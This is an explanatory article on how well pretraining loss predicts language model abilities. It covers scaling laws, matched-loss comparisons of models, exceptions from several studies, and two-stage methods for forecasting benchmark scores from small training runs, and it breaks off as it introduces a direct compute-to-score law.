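# How well pretraining loss and a few capability dimensions predict what language models can do

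## What is pretraining loss, and why might it predict abilities?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers train large models in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts an enormous body of text as well as possible. In post-training, they train it further, for instance to follow instructions. The standard measure of pretraining is the pretraining loss, a single number that is lower when the model predicts text from outside its training data better.

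People want models for abilities such as answering exam questions correctly or writing working code. A large training run usually costs too much to repeat, so developers want to know beforehand what the finished model will be able to do. They can forecast its loss fairly well, but it is much less clear whether that forecast also predicts its abilities.

### From predicted tokens to a loss

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The cross-entropy loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model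 gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is 2.53. A model that put all its probability on the right token would have a loss of zero.

Pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over many positions in text that the model did not train on, so many papers call it validation loss. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 nats per token is a perplexity of e^2.0, or about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

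Both numbers depend on the tokenizer. Long tokens are harder to predict than short ones, but a text contains fewer of them, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models with the same tokenizer. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the loss in nats per token by the number of tokens per byte and dividing by ln 2. For example, the model with a loss of 2.0 has a loss of 2.89 bits per token, which is 0.72 bits per byte if its tokens average four bytes. A second model with five-byte tokens and a loss of 2.4 has a much worse perplexity, 11.0, but it predicts the text better, at 0.69 bits per byte.

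Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokenizer. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed it for models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. On English web text, the result varied with vocabulary size and was lowest at about 24,000 tokens.

### How loss depends on size and data

The loss depends mostly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. These also determine the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameters, so compute is roughly 6ND.

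Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this law to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes it as essentially the best performance achievable on a given dataset. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by its finite amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table illustrates the formula by applying these constants to two very different models.

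| Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 7 billion | 40 trillion | 0.183 | 0.064 | 1.94 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

The small model makes up for its size with data, at nearly three times the compute.

The exact figures are unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed much of the original data from the published plots and found that the 2022 constants fit it poorly. Their own constants, with E at 1.82, give the larger model a loss of 1.97. With these constants, a 7-billion-parameter model cannot get below 2.00 however much data it trains on, but a model with roughly 30 billion parameters could match the larger one if trained on about 5 trillion tokens. Even so, many combinations of size and data give the same loss.

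Nor is the small model with a great deal of data a mere curiosity. Hoffmann's team recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, and developers now go far beyond that, partly because a smaller model is cheaper to run. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts OLMo-7B, an open model that its developers trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, at 17.5 times the recommended amount. (The 7-billion-parameter model in the table would be at nearly 290 times, which is extreme.)

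If two models of different sizes but equal loss can do the same things, a forecaster needs only the loss and can ignore how each model reached it. If the larger model is better at, say, mathematics, loss alone isn't enough to predict abilities. Matched-loss comparisons test this directly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) take models with equal loss to have the same abilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

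### How researchers measure what a model can do

A downstream task is any test of ability other than predicting the pretraining text. It is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including medicine and mathematics. Each question has four options, so the chance level, the average score from random guessing, is 25%. A score of 26% is therefore almost no evidence of ability. For problems with open answers, such as arithmetic word problems, the chance level is close to zero.

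Since accuracy has a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100%, a straight line cannot describe it for long. Researchers often fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs flat, climbs and flattens again:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here c is the chance level, x is the predictor (with its sign reversed if it is a loss), m is the value of x halfway up the climb, and k is the steepness of the climb.

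Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of models ranked by loss with their order ranked by score. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order). Because low loss should go with high scores, perfect agreement between loss and ability shows up as −1. The measure ignores the size of the gaps between models. If accuracy rises from 25% to 26% over ten models and then jumps to 80% at the eleventh, the rank correlation can still be perfect, though nobody could have forecast the jump from the first ten. The more familiar Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line.

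A base model has been through pretraining only. Most work on loss and ability concerns base models, partly because of the view that a model acquires many of its final capabilities in pretraining, which *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) takes from earlier research. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developers save partway through training, so one training run can yield many pairs of loss and score. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. Its members differ in little besides scale, whereas models from different families may differ in almost everything.

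### Why a lower loss should bring better answers

The link between loss and ability begins with an identity. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, write the probability that a model gives to an answer y after a question x as

p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x))

where ℓ is the task loss, the loss on the correct answer given the question, added up over the answer's tokens. An answer with a task loss of 0.7 nats has a probability of 50%; at 0.5 nats it has 61%. So anything that lowers the task loss makes the right answer more likely, by definition.

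It is reasonable to expect models with lower pretraining loss to have lower task loss, but this has to be tested. Much ordinary text is in effect questions with their answers. Jurafsky and Martin give the sentences "The square root of 4 is 2" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is Virginia Woolf", whose last words are hard to predict without some arithmetic or some knowledge of literature. A model that improves at predicting text in general should therefore often improve at predicting answers too. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) gives some theoretical support, proving under its assumptions that a small enough prediction error forces a model to put high probability on the set of plausible next tokens, though a plausible token may not be the correct one.

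In an early example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion, but over four times as much data. Chinchilla had lower bits per byte on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text; on web pages, for example, it reached 0.667 against Gopher's 0.691. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. A difference of a few hundredths of a bit per byte therefore accompanied a large gain in ability. But the models also differed in optimiser and slightly in data mix, and the four exceptions included tests of mathematical induction and logical argument, which are important skills.

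### Why it might not

Pretraining loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them bear on any one task. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation. If a model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 nats to 0.1, the probability it gives to the right result rises from 5% to 90%, but its pretraining loss falls by only 0.003 nats. Other differences between two training runs can easily obscure a change that small, and a model could just as well lower its loss by the same amount by getting slightly better at predicting punctuation.

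Pretraining loss is an average over tokens whose individual losses can change very differently during training. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked token losses as a model with about a billion parameters trained further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Loss fell notably on only 26% of the tokens in a validation set. It was low from the start on 51% and rose on 12%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of tokens in natural text count as "key" by their criterion. Perplexity on those tokens has a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the other 91% has almost none. If this holds generally, pretraining loss predicts abilities only to the extent that improvement on the key tokens tracks improvement on the rest.

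Du and colleagues also caution that a test question may be unlike anything in the pretraining text, and that how well a model handles unfamiliar material may depend on things other than its loss, such as its size. This concern applies to the two models in the table.

Even knowing a model's exact task loss would not be enough to determine its accuracy, because loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) gives the example of the sentence "Where's my tiramisu?", which one tokenizer splits into seven tokens. Suppose two models each give the correct token a probability of 0.4 at every step, so their losses are identical. If the first model spreads the remaining 0.6 thinly over many tokens, the correct token is always its top choice and it writes the sentence perfectly. If the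 second model puts 0.5 on a single wrong token at each step, it writes "There'd be calzone!" instead, with all seven tokens wrong.

On multiple-choice questions, part of the task loss is unrelated to choosing the right option. For one of their untrained models, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct MMLU answer into about 95 bits for producing any of the listed options and 40 bits for picking the right one, which is the part that accuracy depends on. A model can therefore lower its task loss by learning what the options look like as text, without getting better at telling which one is correct.

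Loss sometimes falls during training while a particular ability gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested checkpoints of Pythia 160M, a small open model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John". Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on general text fell continuously from 3.73 to 2.68, while its accuracy on the name task dropped below chance and then recovered. This is one narrow task and a very small model, so the result refutes only the strong claim that every ability improves whenever loss does. The weaker claim, that abilities improve on average as loss falls, fits the results of *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which compared eight ways of training a model with 150 million parameters. Every variant that lowered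 the loss also beat the baseline's mean accuracy of 41.0% on five benchmarks, but ranking the variants by loss gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The paper attributes the mismatch to noise in the scores of such small models.

### A second predictor: the scores themselves

The other way to predict abilities uses benchmark scores instead of the loss, which developers do not always publish. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a score matrix), many columns rise and fall together. A few capability dimensions, which are weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models, may then be able to replace dozens of scores and predict performance on a new task. How many dimensions are needed has to be measured. In a small example, *MobileLLM-R2* (2026)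 predicted how well models would perform after post-training from their earlier benchmark results, and found that highly correlated benchmarks added little to one another. Coding benchmarks carried 37.7% of the predictive weight, more than any other category, so the choice of scores to include also matters.

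## Do models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities?

Models with the same pretraining loss mostly have the same abilities if they were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Even when their sizes are very different, they get nearly the same scores on most tasks that researchers have tried. The exceptions are usually score differences of a few points, which matter most when choosing between two models whose losses are close.

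### The matched-loss comparison

In a matched-loss comparison, researchers train models that differ in size, amount of data or some part of the training recipe, then compare their task scores at checkpoints with the same pretraining loss. Suppose a small model reaches a loss of 2.0 after 2 trillion tokens and a large one reaches it after 300 billion. If only the loss matters, the two checkpoints should do equally well on a trivia test, even though the large model will do better later in its run. Two runs seldom hit exactly the same loss, so researchers plot score against loss for many checkpoints and see whether the different sizes fall on one curve or several.

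Training details can distort comparisons of models by loss. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, towards the end of a run, and this lowers the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than a model whose training was scheduled to end at that point. The choice between training loss and loss on held-out text also matters. Training loss, measured on the text the model is learning from, is close to held-out loss while all the text is new, but falls below it once the model has seen the same text many times.

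Loss and score can be highly correlated even when models with the same loss have different scores. If a large model scored 3 points above a small one at every loss, and both models' scores rose linearly by 30 points as loss fell, the Pearson correlation over all the checkpoints would still be −0.985. The relevant measure is the gap between models' scores at the same loss.

### Three sizes on one curve

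Xia, Artetxe and colleagues made an early version of this comparison in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2023). They followed checkpoints of OPT, a family of open models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that perplexity predicted scores on multiple-choice tasks regardless of model size.

For their main experiment, Du and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all using the same tokenizer, architecture and mixture of four parts English to one part Chinese. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. Testing a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens gave roughly 200 points across the three models for each of 12 tests. The table gives the correlations between training loss and score, with all three sizes pooled.

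| Kind of task | English test | Spearman | Pearson | Chinese test | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996 | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984 | −0.982 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation | HellaSwag | −0.996 | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986 | −0.985 |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.977 | −0.963 | C3 | −0.988 | −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978 | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947 | −0.972 |
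| Exam questions | MMLU | −0.804 | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | −0.975 | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | −0.829 |

On the plots, the points for the three model sizes overlap. At a loss of about 2.00, the TriviaQA scores of two of the models are indistinguishable. This overlap, judged by eye, is the main evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities. By the arithmetic above, even with a correlation of −0.994, the scores of two model sizes could differ consistently by about 6% of the score range. The correlation does rule out a large gap, which is impressive given that the largest model has 21 times as many parameters as the smallest.

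The exams and maths problems have weaker correlations because scores on them stay at chance until the loss falls to about 2.2. Scores near chance are in random order, which lowers the rank correlation, and the bend in the curve where scores start to rise lowers the Pearson correlation. On GSM8K, only the Pearson correlation is weak.

The loss predicted the Chinese scores about as well as the English ones, even though it was averaged over both languages and dominated by English. Du and colleagues infer that the model learns English and Chinese tokens in similar ways. If so, the average predicts both sets of scores because the losses on the two languages fall together, which might not happen with a different mixture of text.

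Nearly all of these checkpoints come from partway through a learning-rate schedule, so the team trained 28 more models from scratch, each with a schedule that ended at its last training token. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. On the eight tests where they scored above chance, their final results again fell largely on one curve.

The pattern also holds for models from other developers. For LLaMA, Meta's family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, Du and colleagues read losses and scores on six tasks from the published plots. Most points followed one trend, but early in its training, at losses above 1.8, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that Meta may have smoothed its curves, which would distort the earliest points most, and the outliers cover only the first tenth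 of the training tokens. If size added abilities beyond those that loss accounts for, the larger model would be expected to do better than the smaller ones at the same loss. The Pythia family, whose developers published their checkpoints, also fits the pattern.

### Repeated text and different architectures

Developers who run short of fresh text can train on the same text several times, or have another model paraphrase it. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) tested both methods on models of 14 to 600 million parameters. Some runs repeated the same text 64 times, and others added up to 16 paraphrases of each document, in formats such as tables or questions and answers. The comparison has to use held-out loss, because a model can lower its training loss by memorising the text.

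Average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve against held-out loss for all the strategies and sizes. Bits per byte on the correct answers did too, on tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval, a coding test, where models this small get almost nothing right. The second result is less surprising because bits per byte is itself a loss. Averaging accuracy over several tests can also hide deviations that cancel out. Still, the results extend the pattern to models trained on quite different versions of the same material.

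Lourie and colleagues call the pattern the perplexity–capability correspondence, and they expect it to hold even for abilities that nobody can predict. They credit the finding to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who also varied the data. Their fuller claim is that models with the same loss have a similar distribution of scores, so two individual models may still differ.

They tested the correspondence on two placements of the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a steady range. A pre-norm network rescales before each block's computation, and a post-norm network rescales after the block's output is added to its input. For each design, the team trained hundreds of models with 4 to 134 million parameters, choosing the learning rate, the number of layers and other settings at random. On tests that such small models can partly do, such as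 the easier set of ARC science questions, all the models followed a common trend between loss and score. The variety of settings makes this a broad test, but the models are tiny and can do only a small part of what larger models can.

### Exceptions at equal or lower loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues described a counterexample in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023). On simplified datasets, they trained models until the loss was as low as it could go. Performance on downstream tasks still changed when they trained for longer, enlarged the model or switched to another optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Their explanation is that many parameter settings reach the same minimum loss. Some of these minima are flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss, and others are sharp. The random noise in ordinary training pushes a model towards flat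 minima, and the flatter models did better. The experiments don't show how much this matters for ordinary base models, because large models trained on natural text stop well short of the lowest possible loss, and these downstream tests involved further training on each task.

In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) found exceptions at a more realistic scale. They trained two pre-norm models with 3 billion parameters on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 512 layers and the other with 128 layers that were twice as wide. The wide model ended with a clearly lower training loss, but the two models' averages over 14 tests were almost equal (52.2 for the wide model and 52.3 for the deep one). The deep model scored higher on GSM8K (38.1 to 35.3) and C-Eval (61.4 to 57.8), while the wide model scored higher on eight tests, mostly of common sense and everyday knowledge.

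Chen and Wei take this as a sign that depth helps with reasoning. But the deep model was also trained at twice the wide model's learning rate. In a separate set of runs, the same deep design trained at the wide model's learning rate averaged 49.4 and scored 31.1 on GSM8K, below the wide model on both. So the higher learning rate may explain the advantage as much as depth does.

Their second exception concerns KEEL, a variant of post-norm that they designed for very deep networks. At the lowest of three learning rates, a KEEL model had a slightly higher training loss than the matching pre-norm model but a higher average score (50.5 against 49.5). This time GSM8K scores hardly differed (30.5 and 30.3), and one of the largest gains was on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test (53.2 against 48.6). Lourie and colleagues saw no such effect of normalization, but a one-point gap would be hard to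 see among the scattered results of very small models.

The largest discrepancy comes from *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), a study of models trained many times on the same text. Min varied the batch size, which is the number of text sequences processed between parameter updates. Min also tried DiLoCo, a method that trains several copies of a model separately for a while before an outer optimiser combines their changes. All the runs in the table made the same number of parameter updates.

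| Training method | Passes over the text | Held-out loss | HellaSwag (%) | Mean of eight tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 512 | 12 | 3.091 | 40.7 | 45.7 |
| Batch of 1,024 | 24 | 3.122 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Batch of 1,024 with DiLoCo | 24 | 3.128 | 45.8 | 47.0 |

On HellaSwag, the lower a model's loss, the lower its accuracy. In the runs with a batch size of 512, accuracy rose by 5.7 points as loss fell from 3.221 to 3.091. At that rate, the lowest-loss model's lead of 0.037 nats should have put it about 1.6 points ahead in accuracy, but it was 5.1 points behind.

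Some of this gap is probably an artefact, because Min reports the best of four DiLoCo configurations separately for each measure, so the loss and accuracy in the last row may come from different runs. But of the two ordinary runs, the one with the lower loss also has the lower accuracy. The model with the lowest loss had the lowest bits per byte on the correct HellaSwag answers, 0.898 against 0.903 with DiLoCo. It gave the correct answers more probability, as its loss would suggest, but ranked them above the wrong ones less often. One possible reason is that many passes over the same text make a model overconfident, which raises its loss without changing which option it ranks first.

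### How much the exceptions matter

Most of these gaps are small compared with the changes that come with scale. When Chen and Wei increased the depth of their pre-norm models from 64 to 1,024 layers, the average score rose from 37.9 to 57.9 and the GSM8K score from 9.6 to 49.8. The exceptions amount to about one point on an average of many tests and three to five points on single tests. This comparison slightly overstates how well loss predicts ability, because several of the exceptions compare a model with higher loss to one with lower loss. At exactly equal loss, the gaps would probably be wider.

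Many of these gaps are also close to the noise in the scores. Min trained models on three separate samples of text and found that the standard deviation of their losses was at most 0.0032 nats, so a difference of 0.03 is real. Benchmark scores are much less stable. Two of the small models in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* had losses of 3.909 and 3.910 but mean accuracies of 41.2% and 42.5%. One test, COPA, accounts for 0.8 points of that 1.3-point difference. Chen and Wei report no repeat runs, so a one-point gap in their averages might disappear in a repeat run.

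Loss is therefore a good guide to models' abilities when their losses differ by a few tenths of a nat. When two training recipes differ by only a few hundredths, the optimiser or architecture can affect abilities as much as the lower loss does, so a developer also has to test the models' abilities directly.

### Why a shared curve is not a forecast

If pretraining loss corresponded perfectly to ability, a single curve would relate loss to score for every model trained on the same data. That would not be enough to predict abilities, because a forecast also requires knowing the shape of the curve at losses no model has yet reached. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is "not always predictable or even monotonic", which means that on some tasks a lower loss can bring a lower score.

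They argue that the correspondence is still useful for choosing between architectures. If one design reaches every loss with less compute than another, it also needs less compute to reach any point on the curve, wherever the good scores turn out to be. In their comparison, pre-norm was more efficient at the sizes they trained. Their predictions for larger sizes depended on how they fitted the loss. If both designs had the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead, but if each had its own, post-norm eventually overtook it.

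Even when models with the same pretraining loss perform alike, their results may reveal little about how larger models will perform. The 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained all scored close to 25% on MMLU, which is consistent with models at the same loss having the same abilities. But those results alone gave no reason to expect that accuracy would start to climb in larger models trained for longer on the same text.

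## How is a task score forecast from small training runs?

To forecast a large model's score on a task, developers train a series of much smaller models with the same recipe, fit curves to their results and extend the curves to the planned model. Most published methods do this in two stages, predicting loss from compute and then score from loss. Forecasts made with about 1% of the large model's compute can come within two points of the true accuracy on some tests and miss by ten on others.

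### The two-stage forecast, step by step

1. Train the small models. They share the planned model's data, tokenizer and architecture, and they cover as wide a range of compute as the budget allows.
2. Fit loss against compute. The usual curve is a power law, L(C) = E + a/C^b, or the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, which treats parameters and tokens separately. Only finished runs are suitable, because the loss of a mid-run checkpoint is too high.
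3. Fit the task score against loss. If models with the same loss have the same abilities, checkpoints from any point in training can go into this fit, which gives far more data.
4. Extrapolate both. The first curve turns the planned compute into a loss, and the second turns that loss into a score.

Predicting loss first, and then the task score from loss, is useful because loss falls steadily even in the smallest models, while their scores may still be at chance. Training a model too small to do the task therefore still helps predict the large model's loss.

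This example uses invented numbers. A developer plans a run of 10^23 FLOPs and first trains three small models, which together use 1.1% of that compute. Their losses fit a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.70, and the loss above 1.70 shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. Extending the curve to the planned run gives a loss of 2.06. The task is a multiple-choice test with a chance level of 25%, and the developer fits a sigmoid to the three scores. Two sigmoids fit almost equally well: curve A, with a midpoint at a loss of 2.20 and a steepness of 6, and curve B, with a midpoint at 2.15 and a steepness of 5.

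| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Score on curve A (%) | Score on curve B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.20 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| 10^20 | 2.75 | 27.7 | 28.6 |
| 10^21 | 2.435 | 39.7 | 39.5 |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 2.06 | 77.4 | 70.8 |

Suppose the developer picks curve A and forecasts 77.4%. If the large model's loss turns out to be 2.11, the first stage's loss prediction was off by only 2.4%, but curve A gives 72.4% at that loss, so the forecast score was five points too high. The effect of a loss error depends on the slope of the loss-to-score curve at that point. An error of 0.05 nats changes the score by 5.6 points near the midpoint of curve A, but by less than a tenth of a point at a loss of 3.20.

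The second stage can introduce an error even if the first is accurate. The two curves never differ by more than a point on the small models, which is within the noise of many benchmarks, but they are 6.6 points apart at the target. If curve B is right and the loss is 2.11, the true score is 66.2% and the forecast is 11 points too high. The errors from the two stages could also have cancelled out.

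### Four forecasts and their middle quantities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an early public demonstration that small runs could predict a leading model's results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on its internal code from models that used at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval programming problems from models that used at most 1/1,000 of the compute, and recorded these predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI plotted the results for only one group, where the forecast was very accurate. It describes the other forecasts as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI fitted the loss and the pass rate to compute separately, so this was not a two-stage forecast. It also withheld the model's size and compute,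 which makes it hard for others to build on the result.

Later papers give enough detail to compare their methods, which differ mainly in the quantity that links compute to the score. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) uses the loss on held-out web text to predict an average score over many tasks. *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a general loss, but predicts each test separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) and *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) use the loss on the task itself, then convert it to a score with a sigmoid.

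| Method | Middle quantity | What it predicts | Small models | Target models | Compute of the small runs | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Loss on web text | Average error rate on 17 tasks | 11 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | About 5% of the target's | 0.05% to 2.9% (relative) |
| Chen and colleagues | Loss on five kinds of text | Score on each of six tests | 43 million to 3 billion | 7 and 13 billion | 23% and 12% | Up to 5% and 10% (relative) |
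| Meta | Task loss | Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | 40 million to 16 billion, plus Llama 2 models | 405 billion | Largest new run: 0.03% | A slight underestimate |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Task loss | Accuracy on each of eight tests | 190 million to 1.3 billion | 7 and 13 billion | 3.2% and 1.3% | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |

The errors are in different units. A relative error of 10% on a score of 50% is five percentage points. Gadre and colleagues measure relative error against the error rate (the share of wrong answers), while Chen and colleagues measure it against the score.

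### Forecasts from a general loss

The curve that Gadre and colleagues fit is

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the loss and the other three letters are constants. At a very high loss, the error rate is close to ε. It falls faster and faster as the loss comes down, and nothing in the formula makes it level off near zero, so the curve suits models that are still far from perfect scores.

They trained models on three web datasets. For the 6.9-billion-parameter target, the forecast of the average was off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9%, depending on the dataset. The 0.05% is therefore partly luck, though even 2.9% is a good result. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, the forecast error rate was off by 26% on the best dataset and by about 80% on the other two. Averaging helps because forecasts that are too high offset others that are too low. The choice of tasks also helped.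 The 17 tasks were those, out of 46, on which a 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by at least ten points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites later work in which only a minority of such task curves extrapolated reliably.

Forecasting task scores also took more compute than forecasting loss. Gadre and colleagues predicted the target model's loss to within 0.7% using models of up to 411 million parameters. To predict its average task score, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which used about nine-tenths of the compute in the fit. Without that model, the error in the predicted average rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

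Chen and colleagues call their method FLP. In the second stage, they discard every checkpoint that scores less than five points above chance, then fit a straight line to the rest. Checkpoints at chance don't show how fast the score will climb once it starts to rise. (A later section covers the loss threshold, which is the loss at which the climb starts.) The line fitted well and forecast better than a sigmoid, though it would pass 100% if extended far enough.

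The method can discard points and still have enough to fit a curve because it saves 30 checkpoints per run. On most of the tests, a model needed more than 5 × 10^20 FLOPs to beat chance, so a curve fitted only to finished models would have had about three useful points. Fitting score directly to compute, using the same small models, predicted the scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter targets much less accurately.

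The compute saving is modest, however. According to the paper's figures, the 12 small models together took nearly a quarter as many FLOPs to train as the 7-billion-parameter target, and the largest of them used 84% of those FLOPs. Even that model scored at chance on MMLU, so the team had to use checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU score, with an error of 3.5%.

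### Forecasts from task loss

Meta made the longest extrapolation of the four. It fitted a line relating training compute to task loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, using runs of up to 10^22 FLOPs. The target, Llama 3 405B, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 3,800 times as much. To fit the sigmoid that converts task loss to accuracy, Meta also included its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which used about a fiftieth of the target's compute. Only the first stage, which predicts task loss, therefore had to extrapolate across the full 3,800-fold gap. The Llama 2 models had a different tokenizer and data mix, so including them assumes that a given task loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both families.

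The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive for such a long extrapolation. But Meta shows the result for only one benchmark, and the post-trained version of the model scored 96.9% on it. Even a sizeable error in the predicted loss hardly changes the forecast when scores are that close to the maximum. Chen and colleagues tried Meta's method on their own runs and got poor forecasts, and they attributed this to having fewer data points and less compute than Meta.

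Bhagia and colleagues tested the approach on more tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four model sizes each trained on four amounts of data, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. They measured task loss in bits per byte and fit the Hoffmann formula to it separately for each task. The first fit used the 16 ladder models, averaging the last few checkpoints of each, and the second used about 1,400 checkpoints. They then forecast the task scores of two OLMo 2 models, trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens.

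On four tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag, both forecasts were within about two points of the true accuracy. On ARC-Challenge they were 10.4 and 11.1 points too low, mainly because the first stage had overestimated the task loss by 7% and 9%. Errors tended to be larger on tests where a small model's loss fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints. A developer can measure this fluctuation before training the large model to see which forecasts are likely to be less reliable.

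The MMLU result, like the others, comes from a format that scores each option by the model's loss on its text and takes the option with the lowest loss as the answer. In the more common format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters score at chance in that format, so the ladder could not be used to fit the second stage. The team instead fitted it to checkpoints of the target models, from the first half of one run and the first quarter of the other. The forecasts were then within half a point, but they required much more compute.

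Bhagia and colleagues also tried loss on general web text as the middle quantity, and it worked about as well as task loss for forecasting scores on these ordinary question-answering tests. Across the eight tests, the errors they list average 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger, compared with 3.8 and 4.2 with task loss. General loss did much better on the two ARC tests and worse on most of the others. The team still recommends task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because web text may have little in common with a new task.

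A third candidate compares the probability of the correct option with those of the wrong ones, which is closer to what accuracy measures. It predicted accuracy better than task loss did when the team used the targets' true values. It did worse in a full forecast because its values lie in a narrow range. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. For the larger target, an error of 0.6% in the first stage became an error of 2.9% in PIQA accuracy, and on ARC-Challenge 4.7% became 19.5%. A good intermediate quantity therefore has to be easy to predict as well as closely tied to the score.

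### Skipping the loss

Errors like these are the main argument for fitting the score directly to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a law with only two constants:

−log Q = A / C^α

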